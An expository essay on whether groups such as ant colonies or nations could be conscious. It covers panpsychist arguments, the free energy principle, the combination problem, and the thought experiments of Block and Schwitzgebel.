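# Panpsychism, group consciousness and the free energy principle

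## What it would mean for a group or a system to be conscious

Panpsychism is the view that experience is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. Group consciousness would be experience that a group itself has, in addition to the experiences of its members. The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how systems with a boundary persist. It describes cells, brains, colonies and ecosystems as if they all held beliefs about their surroundings, so some philosophers and scientists have used it to argue that consciousness extends well beyond individual brains. All three subjects bear on the question of what sort of thing can have experiences, and the ant colony is a common test case.

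### What an ant colony does

Red harvester ants live on scattered seeds. A forager leaves the nest, travels up to 20 metres, searches alone until it finds a seed and goes straight home. No ant assesses the food supply as a whole, yet the colony sends out more foragers when seeds are plentiful. *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions* explains that short searches bring successful foragers back at a faster rate, and that this rate governs how many others leave. Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, modelled this process, in which ants respond to how often they touch antennae with one another and need no information about where the food lies.

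Colonies also protect themselves. In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015) put 30 colonies of a small house-hunting ant into poor nests, with better nests within reach. They removed every scout that came out of ten colonies during half an hour, brushed away the same proportion of workers (16% on average) from inside the nests of another ten, and left the last ten alone. Colonies that lost scouts moved to new nests more slowly than the untouched ones. Colonies that lost workers from inside moved faster, at a rate not statistically distinguishable from that of colonies whose nests the researchers had destroyed in an earlier study. The researchers compare the slowdown to the withdrawal reflex of a single animal, but they favour a local mechanism in which ants stay in when their nestmates fail to come back.

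Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, found that ant colonies also respond to heat as a group. Colonies evacuate when the ground becomes too warm, and larger colonies leave at higher temperatures. In their model, this temperature threshold comes from a balance between ants exciting their neighbours and a force that inhibits the whole group, much as in circuits of neurons.

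To ask whether an ant colony is conscious is to ask whether the colony itself feels anything, such as hunger when seeds run short or pain when someone takes its scouts, whether or not the individual ants have feelings. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler, quoted in the magazine Prospect, wrote in 1911 that a colony "behaves as a unitary whole" and is best considered an organism. One could accept this and still not know whether the organism feels anything.

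### Felt experience, and four things that are not it

The usual description of consciousness comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that an organism is conscious when "there is something that it is like to be that organism". There is presumably something it is like to be a bat finding its way by sonar, even if no human can imagine it, and nothing it is like to be a table. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, and it is the sense of "conscious" that matters for the colony.

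The phrase "something it is like" points to phenomenal consciousness more than it defines it. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel thinks that examples work better. His positive examples include a headache, an imagined tune, sudden fear on the road and a dream. His negative examples include the growth of one's fingernails and one's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when one isn't thinking about it. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative examples lack.

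A definition of this kind leaves hard cases open, as it should here. One such case is whether a snail feels a touch on its eyestalk. The answer would be yes by definition if "conscious" meant sensitive to stimuli, and no if it meant able to report on one's own states. Schwitzgebel means neither, so the question remains open. His approach does assume that the examples share a real feature. Keith Frankish, the philosopher to whom Schwitzgebel was replying, denies that phenomenal consciousness exists. If Frankish is right, neither the colony nor anyone else has it.

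Responsiveness is what people most easily mistake for experience. A Venus flytrap and a phone camera are both sensitive to their surroundings, but Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025, *Consciousness science*) see little reason to think that either has perceptual experiences. The colony's heat threshold is responsiveness in this sense. The word "sentience" is ambiguous here, since some writers use it for felt experience and others for mere responsiveness to sensory states.

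Intelligence is also not the same thing as feeling. Cleeremans and colleagues hold that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, experienced nothing when it beat the champion Lee Sedol. They also point to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual areas of the brain respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, although researchers dispute how to interpret those cases. An ant colony that solves a problem no single ant could solve is evidence of what *Individual versus collective cognition*, a review of research on social insects, calls collective cognition. How strongly this suggests that the colony feels anything depends on whether cognition brings feeling with it, which is disputed.

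Agency is a third property that a system could have without having experience. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, counts a system as an agent if it has states that play the role of beliefs, states that play the role of desires, and a capacity to act on the two together. Companies, courts and states can meet that standard. A group agent can also be aware of things, in the sense that it holds information it can use and report. For example, one can ask what the FBI knew during an investigation. List's own university goes to "sleep" in the vacation, when its offices are closed and its mail servers send automatic replies, and it wakes up if the press uncovers a scandal. List insists that this talk of awareness is literal, but also that it leaves open whether the university feels anything.

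List's "awareness" is close to what philosophers call access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. In *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, Friedman and Søvik (2019) extend access consciousness to cover any stimulus that influences later behaviour, even a subliminal one. Ant colonies clearly have access consciousness under this definition, but the definition is so loose that the result is uninteresting.

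The remaining criterion is self-report. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness* entry notes that the most straightforward laboratory benchmark for a conscious state is that the person can report its content. But a report is only evidence of experience. Nagel thought that animals without language have experiences but no beliefs about them at all. There can also be a report without the experience. When a company announces that it is deeply saddened by an accident, we can safely infer only that someone in its press office wrote the statement.

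### Materialism and functionalism

Arguments about conscious groups rely largely on two philosophical positions. The first, materialism, is the view that everything that exists is physical, so the physical facts determine the facts about experience. Materialism alone does not restrict experience to brains, since colonies and countries are physical too.

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, that is, its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. The material does not matter, so a belief or a pain could occur in neurons, in silicon or, in principle, in the interactions between ants.

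One can hold either view without the other. A materialist may think that only living nervous tissue can feel. Someone else may be a functionalist about belief but not about pain, which is roughly List's position. On this view, the right organisation is enough to make a company an agent, but whether it is enough to make a company suffer is a separate question. The best-known reason for separating the two questions again comes from Nagel, who observed that one could ascribe any set of functional states to a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing. Nagel added in a footnote that such robots may be impossible, because anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences. But if so, nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

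### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Panpsychists hold that everything is conscious, or at least that the basic constituents of everything are. Biopsychists hold that every living thing is conscious, and some add that nothing else is. Defenders of group consciousness hold that some groups are conscious. The newest claim is that every system that minimises free energy is conscious. Writers often move from one of these claims to another, although none of the first three implies either of the other two without further premises.

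Begin with panpsychism. Taken with no restriction at all, "everything is conscious" would cover oak trees and ant colonies, provided that a colony counts as one thing. But panpsychists seldom mean that. Present-day ones usually ascribe experience to the smallest physical entities, and they may well deny it to rocks and buildings, which are mere aggregates of those entities. On such a view each electron in an oak could have some faint experience while the oak had none, and likewise for the colony. To get from electrons to oaks or colonies, the panpsychist has to add an account of when small experiences make up a larger one. (Philosophers call the difficulty of giving one the combination problem.)

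Biopsychism holds that every living thing is conscious, including bacteria. It implies nothing about electrons, which are not alive, and a biopsychist who restricts experience to living things has to reject panpsychism. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, argues that whether ants are conscious and whether colonies are conscious are separate questions, and that both can be conscious at once. Some philosophers disagree because they accept an anti-nesting principle, the principle that a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts. For them, conscious ants would count against a conscious colony. Biopsychism implies that a colony is conscious only if the colony is itself a living thing. Wheeler would gladly have called a colony a living thing, but it is much harder to argue that a bank is one.

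Suppose a group such as the United States is conscious because of the way its members exchange information. An electron has no such members, and a patch of moss, though alive, may lack the relevant sort of organisation. Someone who believes in group consciousness can therefore consistently deny that electrons and moss have experiences.

The claim about free energy differs from the others because its scope depends on which systems minimise free energy. If all organisms do, the claim implies that every living thing is conscious. If some colonies and companies do, it implies that some groups are conscious too. A single premise would therefore establish two of the other claims, which is part of its appeal and also the reason it needs a good deal of support. Some theorists who base their accounts of consciousness on the free energy principle do not go that far. *The inner screen model of consciousness*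 (2023) notes that the principle applies to all organisms and far beyond them, and proposes an additional structure that a system must have to be conscious.

### What the free energy principle claims

According to the free energy principle, anything that persists as the kind of thing it is must, on the whole, stay out of states with high surprisal. Surprisal, or simply surprise, is a measure of how improbable a state is, and it can be high without anyone feeling surprised. A goldfish, for example, spends its life within a narrow range of conditions, so being out of water is a state of high surprisal for a goldfish.

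Variational free energy is never less than surprisal, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low. *The free-energy principle* (Friston, 2010) defines free energy in terms of a generative model, a set of expectations about how states of the world produce sensory data. A system can lower its free energy by changing its expectations to fit the data, which corresponds to perception, or by acting on the world so that the data fit its expectations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states the principle in a very bold general form: "if something exists, then its dynamics must minimize variational free energy". Whether the mathematics justifies the word "must" is a separate question, as is whether the "expectations" are anything more than a way of describing the system.

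Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, proposed the free energy principle in the mid-2000s, first to explain the responses of the cortex and then as a unified theory of the brain, covering action, perception and learning. Friston and others later extended it to living things in general, and then to every system that persists. The mathematical foundations came after these claims. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a mathematician who had worked with Friston, describes the principle as a physicist's intuition that had still lacked rigorous foundations, and aims to provide them. In the abstract of the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), Maxwell Ramstead, one of Friston's co-authors, listed the principle's later uses as a mathematical theory of "every" "thing", a metaphysics of mind, a theory of consciousness and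 a formal theory of meaning. Ramstead commented that it is difficult to see how all of this could be true at once.

### From the principle to experience

An argument from the free energy principle to the conclusion that an ant colony is conscious needs three links.

The colony must really have the boundary and the beliefs that the theory ascribes to it. It is unclear where the boundary lies, since it might run around the nest, around all the ants wherever they are, or around the ants and their scent trails. The beliefs are no easier to locate. In *Active Inferants* (2021), Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, including Friston, simulated ants foraging in a T-shaped maze where the food switched arms every 500 steps. Each simulated ant sensed only its immediate surroundings, preferred to move towards denser scent, and laid scent on the way home from a successful trip. Together the ants formed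 trails like those of real colonies. But the decision process in the model belongs to a single forager, "not the colony as an entity", so the simulation produces collective foraging without any collective belief. The colony could also be modelled as one reasoner, and Friedman and colleagues mention work that treats it as a "Bayesian superorganism". If both descriptions fit the same behaviour, we need a further reason to say that the colony itself has beliefs.

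The beliefs must also amount to a mind. In this literature a belief is a probability distribution that a theorist reads off a system's internal states, and very simple systems can have such beliefs. List remarks that even a thermostat might count as an agent, with a belief about the temperature and a desire about what it should be, but that saying so adds little when a mechanical explanation is available. A defender of the colony's mind will want to show that it does more than a thermostat. Friedman and Søvik point out that colonies plan over months and years and adjust to their neighbours, which suggests that they distinguish to some extent between what they cause and what they do not. They also report an interview in which Friston agreed that colonies plan but found it unclear whether they entertain counterfactuals, that is, whether they represent the results of actions they might not take.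 Friedman and Søvik suggest a possible case, in which interactions among the workers simulate a hungrier colony than the real one and so stimulate foraging, but they say that hardly anyone has done the experiments.

The mind must also feel. This link needs what List calls a bridge principle, a rule that states which functional or physical conditions bring experience with them. A good one is hard to write. "Wherever there is agency, there is experience" would count companies as conscious, and quite possibly thermostats. Requiring thoughts about one's own thoughts would also include some groups, but it might exclude most animals. Requiring a mammalian or similar brain excludes every actual group without explaining what is special about brains. List suggests that a rule should classify clear cases correctly, such as dogs and chairs, before anyone trusts it on groups. That seems right, but it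 limits the use of the ant colony as a test. Friedman and Søvik propose to run theories of consciousness on the colony much as one checks a doubtful scale with a known weight, but nobody knows whether a colony is conscious. The exercise can reveal what a theory's supporters are committed to, which they may find embarrassing, but it cannot show that the theory is wrong about colonies.

The free energy principle does not contain a bridge principle. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) acknowledges that active inference, the account of perception and action that goes with the free energy principle, is not a theory of consciousness. To derive one, the paper adds the conjecture that the contents of experience correspond "in some way" to the states of the world that the system infers.

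## Philosophical arguments that consciousness is found throughout nature

Panpsychists think the basic constituents of matter have very simple experiences. If they are right, nobody has to explain how experience arose from something entirely without it. Most other attempts to explain consciousness start with matter that feels nothing, and so have to find the conditions under which feeling appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* notes that the view philosophers take seriously today concerns experience and not thought, so panpsychists do not believe that electrons have hopes and dreams. Panpsychists are a minority among academic philosophers. Scientific American reports surveys in which slightly more than half of academic philosophers accept physicalism (roughly, materialism) and about a third reject it, and panpsychism is only one of the alternatives to physicalism.

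### The argument from intrinsic nature

Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington arrived at this argument independently in the late 1920s. Galen Strawson and Philip Goff defend versions of it today, and David Chalmers thinks the resulting view is promising. The argument is as follows.

1. Physics gives us only the dispositions of matter, that is, what matter does or would do in various circumstances.
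2. Anything with dispositions also has an intrinsic nature, a way that it is in itself.
3. The only intrinsic nature we know is experience, and we know it because some matter, the matter of our brains, has it.
4. Without a reason to think otherwise, the simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter has the same kind of nature.
5. So matter in general involves experience.

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff illustrates the first premise with the electron. Knowing that an electron has negative charge means knowing that it repels other negatively charged things and attracts positively charged ones. We can describe this behavior as precisely as we like and still not know what the thing doing the repelling is.

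Dispositional essentialists reject the second premise. They think a description of everything an electron is disposed to do is a complete description of the electron. The usual objection is that this leads to a regress. We understand flammability only because we know what burning is. But if burning is itself just a disposition to produce something else, and that something is another disposition, the explanation is never complete. Russell complained that everything would then be "each other's washing". An essentialist could reply that we understand dispositions as a network, much as we understand a bishop in chess by learning how all the pieces move. This dispute is unresolved, and a physicalist need not take the essentialist's side. Goff allows that a physicalist may accept intrinsic natures underneath the dispositions, provided those natures are not tailored to account for consciousness.

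The fourth premise seems to me the weakest. Goff compares the choice to the one between Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's earlier theory, which made the same predictions. Physicists preferred Einstein's because it was simpler, although it conflicted more with common sense. But this argument generalises from a biased sample. We can know matter from the inside only if it feels, so we would have exactly the same evidence if nearly all other matter felt nothing. Goff can fairly answer that critics have no rival account of what matter is in itself, but critics can simply admit that they don't know.

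### Veit and Goff on the blind neuroscientist

The third premise assumes that having an experience tells us what it is. Goff debated this in February 2026 with Walter Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading who thinks that consciousness evolved to help animals make difficult trade-offs. The debate began when Goff commented on Veit's essay about whether science will ever explain consciousness, and it lasted five days. In *My Debate With Philip Goff*, Veit (2026) thinks that no real winner emerged.

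Goff's main example was a neuroscientist who has been blind from birth. Goff argued that she will never know what it is like to see red, however much she learns about colour vision, so science leaves out something about that experience. Veit answered that she could learn something about it, and that people who study bats have a much better idea than the rest of us of what it is like to be one. Goff agreed that she could learn a good deal about the structure of colour experience, such as its quantitative relations, but asked again whether she would know its qualitative character.

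Veit also put a dilemma to Goff. If science never reaches the intrinsic nature of anything, then it hasn't really explained non-conscious phenomena either, and consciousness is not a special problem. If science does sometimes explain what things fundamentally are, then it might do so for consciousness. I think a panpsychist can accept the first option, because an account of what water does answers everything we wanted to know about water, whereas someone who asks about pain wants to know about the feeling. But this reply works only if we have some grasp of the feeling apart from what pain does. Goff thinks we plainly do. He says a physicalist could disagree by holding either that our concept of pain is really a concept of what pain does, or that the concept doesn't reveal what pain is. He finds both extremely implausible. Many physicalists find the second quite natural, and it is hard to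 see what further example would persuade either side.

Veit's other objections are about method. *Is consciousness everywhere?*, published in January 2026, compares panpsychists to creationists because both treat the unfinished state of a science as proof that it must fail. This is fair to some of the rhetoric, but it misses the argument from intrinsic nature, whose first premise would be just as true of a completed physics. Veit raises a stronger objection by retelling a story about the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Goff once assured Dennett that panpsychism contradicted nothing in Dennett's view of physics or evolution and only added an account of the intrinsic nature of the processes involved. Dennett asked whether there was grant money for this and, on hearing that there was quite a lot, said it sounded attractive, "because there's no work to do!" If panpsychism is compatible with every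 result in biology, then no result in biology can support it, and its defenders must rely on philosophical argument alone. One reply, in *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial* on the blog footnotes2plato, is that Veit relies on philosophical argument too, since no experiment can establish that our best models describe all there is.

### The argument from continuity

The mathematician William Clifford argued in 1874 that consciousness could not have entered the world at any particular point in evolution. William James argued similarly in 1890 that we should try every way of thinking about consciousness on which it does not burst into the universe as something wholly new. In premises:

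1. Our consciousness came about through gradual processes.
2. If there was once no consciousness at all, there must have been a sharp break between the last things without it and the first things with it.
3. Gradual processes contain no sharp breaks.
4. So there was never a time with no consciousness at all, and something of the same kind exists in the simplest organisms and in the matter from which they came.

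In his own statement of the argument, Clifford went as far down as the amoeba, which he supposed had something "inconceivably simple to us" but of the same nature as our consciousness. Extending the argument to electrons requires a further claim, that there is also no sharp break between living and lifeless things. A biopsychist, who attributes consciousness only to living things, would not extend it to electrons.

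The second premise is doubtful as it stands, because many things begin gradually. Latin turned into French without there being a first speaker of French, and it doesn't follow that the Romans spoke a little French. A panpsychist therefore has to argue that consciousness is different because it has no borderline cases. On this view, either there is something it is like to be a creature, however dim, or there is nothing. Goff has argued for panpsychism in this way, and in 2021 similar reasoning led Michael Tye, until then an influential materialist, to hold that a key element of consciousness was always present in the smallest things. Our difficulty in imagining a state that is neither an experience nor the absence of one may not tell us much about whether such states exist, because we are always conscious when we imagine things.

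The third premise is also open to objection, because a gradual process can have an abrupt result. Water that cools gradually still freezes at a definite temperature. Strawson would reply that we can understand such cases. The way molecules attract and slide past one another explains why a mass of them is liquid, though no single molecule is. We have no comparable explanation of why a mass of unfeeling particles should feel, and Strawson thinks it unacceptable that experience should appear with no reason in the nature of those particles.

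This argument against emergence is separate from the argument from continuity, which seems to need it. The argument against emergence does not quite lead to panpsychism, because matter may have some property, which we have not discovered and may never discover, that is not experience but from which experience intelligibly follows. Nagel, who gave a similar argument in 1979, left room for that possibility. Panpsychists also have to show that larger minds follow intelligibly from smaller ones, which is difficult.

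### Beni's version with the free energy principle

Majid Beni, a philosopher at Middle East Technical University, has tried to give both arguments a scientific basis. *A free energy reconstruction of arguments for panpsychism* (Beni, 2023) uses the free energy principle to replace a premise in each.

Beni uses the free energy principle in the argument from continuity to argue that there is no sharp break. He starts from the thesis of mind-life continuity, roughly the idea that mind is an enriched form of the organisation found in all living things. He then argues that the principle provides no objective criterion for separating the living from the inanimate. If mind is continuous with life, and life with everything else, then there is no natural point at which mind stops. This supplies the step from amoebas to lifeless matter that is missing from Clifford's appeal to evolution.

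The problem with Beni's argument is that two things can be very different even if a theory does not distinguish them. Newton's laws of motion do not distinguish a cat from a sack of flour of the same weight, but this is not evidence that flour is alive to any degree. The more widely the free energy principle applies, the less surprising it is that both living and lifeless things satisfy it. Beni's conclusion follows only if whatever matters for mind is among the features that the principle picks out. A critic can accept everything Beni claims about the principle and still look for the difference between life and non-life in metabolism or reproduction.

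Beni's version of the argument from intrinsic nature relies on temporal depth, which is how far ahead a system's generative model predicts, particularly when predicting the results of alternative actions. Someone who considers how life would go in each of two jobs before choosing one is temporally deep, unlike a thermostat that responds only to the present temperature. Beni takes temporal depth to be central to the account of consciousness based on the free energy principle, and argues that even evolution can be modelled as temporally deep. We can't check directly whether evolution also models itself this way, because we have no access to its perspective. Beni concludes that we must therefore reason by analogy from our own case, and that evolution involves consciousness.

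We know from our own case that matter can have experience as its intrinsic nature, and the older argument extends this to other matter. Beni starts instead from our knowledge that a temporally deep system can have experience, and extends this to evolution. The analogy therefore depends on evolution being temporally deep. Evolution can be modelled that way, but this doesn't show that it compares possible futures. On the usual understanding, natural selection makes no such comparison. Variants arise, some leave more descendants than others, and no part of the process represents what would have happened otherwise. Our lack of access to evolution's perspective isn't evidence that it has one, since we would equally lack access if there were no such perspective.

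Beni's conclusion is also unexpected for a panpsychist. Russell's argument, if it works, is about electrons, whereas one could accept Beni's conclusion while denying that any electron feels anything. It concerns a process that involves countless organisms over billions of years, so it is closer to a claim about a very large group. Other theorists who start from the free energy principle do not draw this conclusion, and Friston, Wiese and Hobson reject panpsychism in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*.

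### Tomasik on computation

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, arrives at a kind of panpsychism that does not posit hidden intrinsic natures. *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (Tomasik, 2014) begins with a thought experiment. Suppose you gave a stranger a complete physical description of everything a human brain does, without using words like "feeling" or "awareness". The stranger would probably conclude that the brain was an automaton. Since the brain is in fact conscious, Tomasik thinks something must be wrong with the intuitions that lead us to call insects and simple machines automatons.

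Tomasik holds that our consciousness consists entirely of computations in the brain. Some neuroscientists think that only information broadcast widely across the brain is conscious, but local and wide broadcasting differ only in degree, and Tomasik expects the same of any other proposed boundary. He concludes that all computation is conscious to some degree. He counts any lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions as computation, so every physical process, including a falling stone, is conscious to some degree. A giant lookup table that imitates a person by retrieving stored answers would also be conscious, though its consciousness would be of a different and shallower kind than a person's.

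Tomasik thinks everything is conscious to some degree because he treats consciousness as a concept with a centre, and nothing is infinitely far from that centre. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to almost any concept, so that a teaspoon, for example, is also a giraffe to a very slight degree. He also accepts that one could describe his view as "concept creep", the widening of a concept as people become more sensitive to harm. His view is easier to defend than Goff's and much less startling. If a stone's consciousness is only a faint resemblance to what brains do, a physicalist can accept the resemblance and still deny that there is anything it is like to be the stone. For Tomasik the practical question is how much weight to give each kind of computation, and he gives insects far more than plants or bacteria.

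### The combination problem

If Goff is right and every particle in your brain has some minute experience, we still have to explain how those experiences produce yours, which is of a quite different sort. James saw this difficulty in 1890, well before he accepted panpsychism himself. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. He argued that there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere, whether the men stood in a row or packed together, and however hard each thought of his word.

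The men don't talk to one another, whereas neurons (and ants) do interact. But even if each man called out his word in turn, so that all twelve were conscious of the whole sentence, there would still be no obvious reason to believe in a thirteenth consciousness.

In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers divides the combination problem into three. The first is how small subjects of experience make up a larger subject. The second is how a handful of basic qualities, perhaps one for each fundamental physical property, produce every colour, smell and pain we know. The third is how the structure of our experience, with its visual field and separate senses, comes from a brain whose structure looks nothing like it. A solution to one problem may not help with the others, or may even be incompatible with their solutions.

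Most of the discussion has been about subjects. It seems conceivable that any group of subjects could exist, with all their experiences, without any further subject existing. If whatever is conceivable in this way is possible, the existence of small subjects does not guarantee the existence of a large one. Physicalists can question the step from conceivable to possible, but panpsychists are badly placed to do so, because many of them relied on the same step to reject physicalism when they argued from the conceivability of a physical duplicate of a person with no experience. Goff himself concluded in *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009) that small subjects do not guarantee a large one, though he has since looked for ways around this. The problem does less damage to the argument from intrinsic nature than to the argument against emergence, because the argument from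 intrinsic nature was not meant to explain human consciousness.

Panprotopsychists respond that basic entities are not conscious but have special properties that make up consciousness when suitably combined. Chalmers adds two conditions to exclude ordinary materialism. The special properties must be distinct from the structure and dispositions that physicists describe, and someone who knew all about them could in principle work out what experiences they produce. On one version, panqualityism, qualities such as redness exist in matter without anyone experiencing them, and we experience them when they play the right role in an organism. Panprotopsychists therefore do not have to explain how subjects combine, but they must explain how things that are not experiences can make up an experience. They also lose much of the support of the argument from intrinsic nature, which relied on experience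 being the one intrinsic nature we already know.

Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious and that our minds derive from its mind. This removes the need to build large subjects out of small ones. But we can apparently conceive of a conscious universe that contains no conscious creatures, so how our minds derive from the universe's is as obscure as how small subjects combine into large ones. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, a thesis on the two views, finds these two problems almost identical. More recently, Goff has defended a hybrid view in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, in which subjects are fundamentally new when they appear but the character of their experiences is not.

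Luke Roelofs denies that the larger subject needs new experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* explains the idea with an office chair. If the base and the seat each weigh 20 pounds, the chair weighs 40. Adding the chair's weight to the weight of its parts to get 80 would count the same weight twice. Roelofs suggests that experiences might work the same way, so that your experiences just are those of the parts of your brain, and you share them with those parts. If wholes always inherit the experiences of their parts, then conscious particles cannot make up a whole that lacks consciousness, even if we seem able to conceive of one. A critic will reply that we really can conceive of one, so wholes do not always inherit experiences. Points of view are also harder to combine than weights. Sam Coleman argues that part of what makes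 a point of view yours is that you have these experiences and no others, which would prevent two points of view from fitting inside a third.

### Why this leaves groups undecided

James used the example of the twelve men to argue about minds in general, but the men are also a group. He added that we talk of public opinion and the spirit of the age without supposing that either is a consciousness beyond those of individuals. Most panpsychists can agree. They usually take a rock to be a collection of particles with no experience of its own, even if the particles have experiences. A nation could likewise have no experience of its own, whatever its particles and citizens feel.

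Some panpsychists have proposed rules for telling which collections of things are conscious as wholes. Alfred North Whitehead suggested that in lifeless matter the faintly mental activities of the smallest events "thwart each other, and average out", while in a living body something coordinates them. By that standard an ant colony is a better candidate for consciousness than a rock, but only because of how the ants work together, which a materialist could cite just as well. Integrated information theory, which arguably has panpsychist implications, provides a more exact rule. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems, argues more generally that one can investigate which kinds of organisation go with which experiences without settling most disputes about what consciousness is.

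Tomasik is an exception, since his definition makes every physical process, including a nation, conscious to some degree. Roelofs's proposal may be another. If wholes inherit the experiences of their parts without restriction, a nation has a headache whenever one of its citizens does. But this is the citizen's own headache, counted as the nation's too, so it falls short of group consciousness.

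## Thought experiments about conscious groups

Panpsychists can leave open whether a nation feels anything. This is harder for functionalists, because their view implies that a group of people would be in pain if it had a state that played the role of pain. Some philosophers think this implication refutes functionalism, while others think it is a reason to take conscious groups seriously.

### The nation of China

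The best-known example comes from Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which begins with a simple version of functionalism. On this version, having a mind is a matter of following the right machine table. A machine table lists the machine's output and next state for every combination of state and input. Block illustrates this with a drinks machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime gets you a Coke, while a nickel gets you no Coke and moves the machine into a second state. In the second state, another nickel gets you a Coke and returns the machine to the first. The two states can take any physical form, so long as they relate to the coins, the Cokes and each other in this way. On this view, your pain is a state in a much larger table.

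Block then imagines a body that looks like yours but has a team of little men in its hollow head. Each man handles only one square of your machine table, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Suppose the card reads G and a light comes on, signaling a certain sensory input. The man responsible for that combination presses a button that sends a signal to the muscles, and he changes the card to M. None of the men needs to be clever, yet together they make the body behave as you would.

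The nation of China example uses the same setup on a larger scale. Chinese officials persuade a billion people to take part for an hour. Two-way radios connect these people to one another and to an artificial body, and the letters that were on the card are displayed on satellites visible throughout China. Pautz and Stoljar quote Block's verdict in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a volume on his philosophy. He says the whole system could be functionally equivalent to you for that hour, but there is "prima facie doubt" about whether it has any qualitative states, such as the feeling of pain.

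Block concludes that functionalism is too liberal, meaning that functionalists have to ascribe minds to things that lack them. The older view that pain is a particular brain state has the opposite fault, which he calls chauvinism, because on that view a creature without a brain like ours could never be in pain. He argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

The argument depends on our confidence that the nation would feel nothing. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, describes a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who argue that representing the complexity of a mind would take at least 10³⁰ little men, because the table needs a square for every combination of state and input. We cannot picture such a crowd, so our impression that it would feel nothing is worth little. One could instead have people do the work of neurons. A human brain has about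 100 billion neurons, so each of a billion people would do the work of about a hundred. We can at least imagine that, but as the population imitates a brain more closely, it becomes less obvious that the experience would be missing.

About a decade before Block's paper, Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, tried to exclude such cases in *The Nature of Mental States*. He proposed that an organism can feel pain if it has a certain kind of functional organisation, which would include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience and sensors that detect damage. He added the condition that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that separately have that kind of organisation. He meant this to rule out swarms of bees "as single pain feelers". It would presumably rule out the nation of China too, since the participants can all feel pain. But Putnam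 gave no argument for the condition, and it fits badly with the rest of his theory. If feeling pain depends on the roles that parts play and not on what they are made of, it is hard to see why a system whose parts play their roles perfectly should be unable to feel pain just because those parts have feelings of their own.

### From rabbits to the United States

Block treats a conscious nation as an absurdity. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2015), Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that materialists are not justified in being so sure. He means the title literally. The United States, a concrete thing spread out in space with people among its parts, would have a stream of experience in addition to those of its citizens. He argues that materialists who hold some views they already find natural should accept this one too, but he does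 not assert that the United States is conscious.

One of those views is that rabbits are conscious. Rabbits have brains much like ours, and few materialists would deny that a rabbit can feel pain or fear. If rabbits are conscious, a being need not be very intelligent to be conscious.

Materialists also tend to think that an alien could be conscious despite having a very different body, provided that it behaved much as we do. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine Sirian supersquids, sea animals as clever as humans, whose brains lie mostly in their thousand tentacles and whose nerves carry light. They have evolved detachable tentacles, which can roam the ocean while exchanging light signals so quickly that the animal's thinking hardly changes. Supersquids write about their emotions and dreams, and they report a single stream of experience. If they are conscious with their limbs attached, it seems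 arbitrary to say that they stop being conscious when the limbs detach. Schwitzgebel calls the prejudice against scattered things "contiguism".

Schwitzgebel's imagined Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and behave like people, though they think about ten times more slowly. They go to school, hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare. Instead of neurons, their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects, each with its own sense organs and nervous system. The antheads' intelligence comes from the way the insects interact, and no single insect knows anything about Shakespeare. People who had lived and worked with antheads would assume they were conscious, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason for a materialist to change that view on learning about the insects.

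Schwitzgebel then imagines squidbits, relatives of the supersquids that also have detachable limbs but are only about as intelligent as rabbits. Someone who accepts that rabbits and supersquids are conscious has little reason to deny that squidbits are too. He imagines the limbs growing more independent as squidbits evolve, until the central body does little except reproduce and visiting entomologists call it a queen. He doubts that there is a sharp point at which the animal becomes a colony.

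If a group can be conscious even though it is scattered and not very intelligent, the remaining question is whether the United States has whatever materialists think is special about brains. Schwitzgebel considers the usual candidates and two features of living organisms.

| Feature | What Schwitzgebel finds in the United States |
|---|---|
| Exchange of information | By a rough estimate, as many visual links between people as there are connections in a human brain |
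| Flexible pursuit of goals | It responds to attacks, moves its army around mountains and watches for dangerous asteroids |
| Self-monitoring | The Census Bureau counts the population, and the Pentagon monitors its own actions |
| Reports about itself | It can readily state its unemployment rate, but not how many foreign spies have infiltrated the CIA |
| Social behaviour | It threatens other countries, fights them and makes peace with them |
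| A history that gives its representations meaning | It has long had causal contact with the natural and social world |
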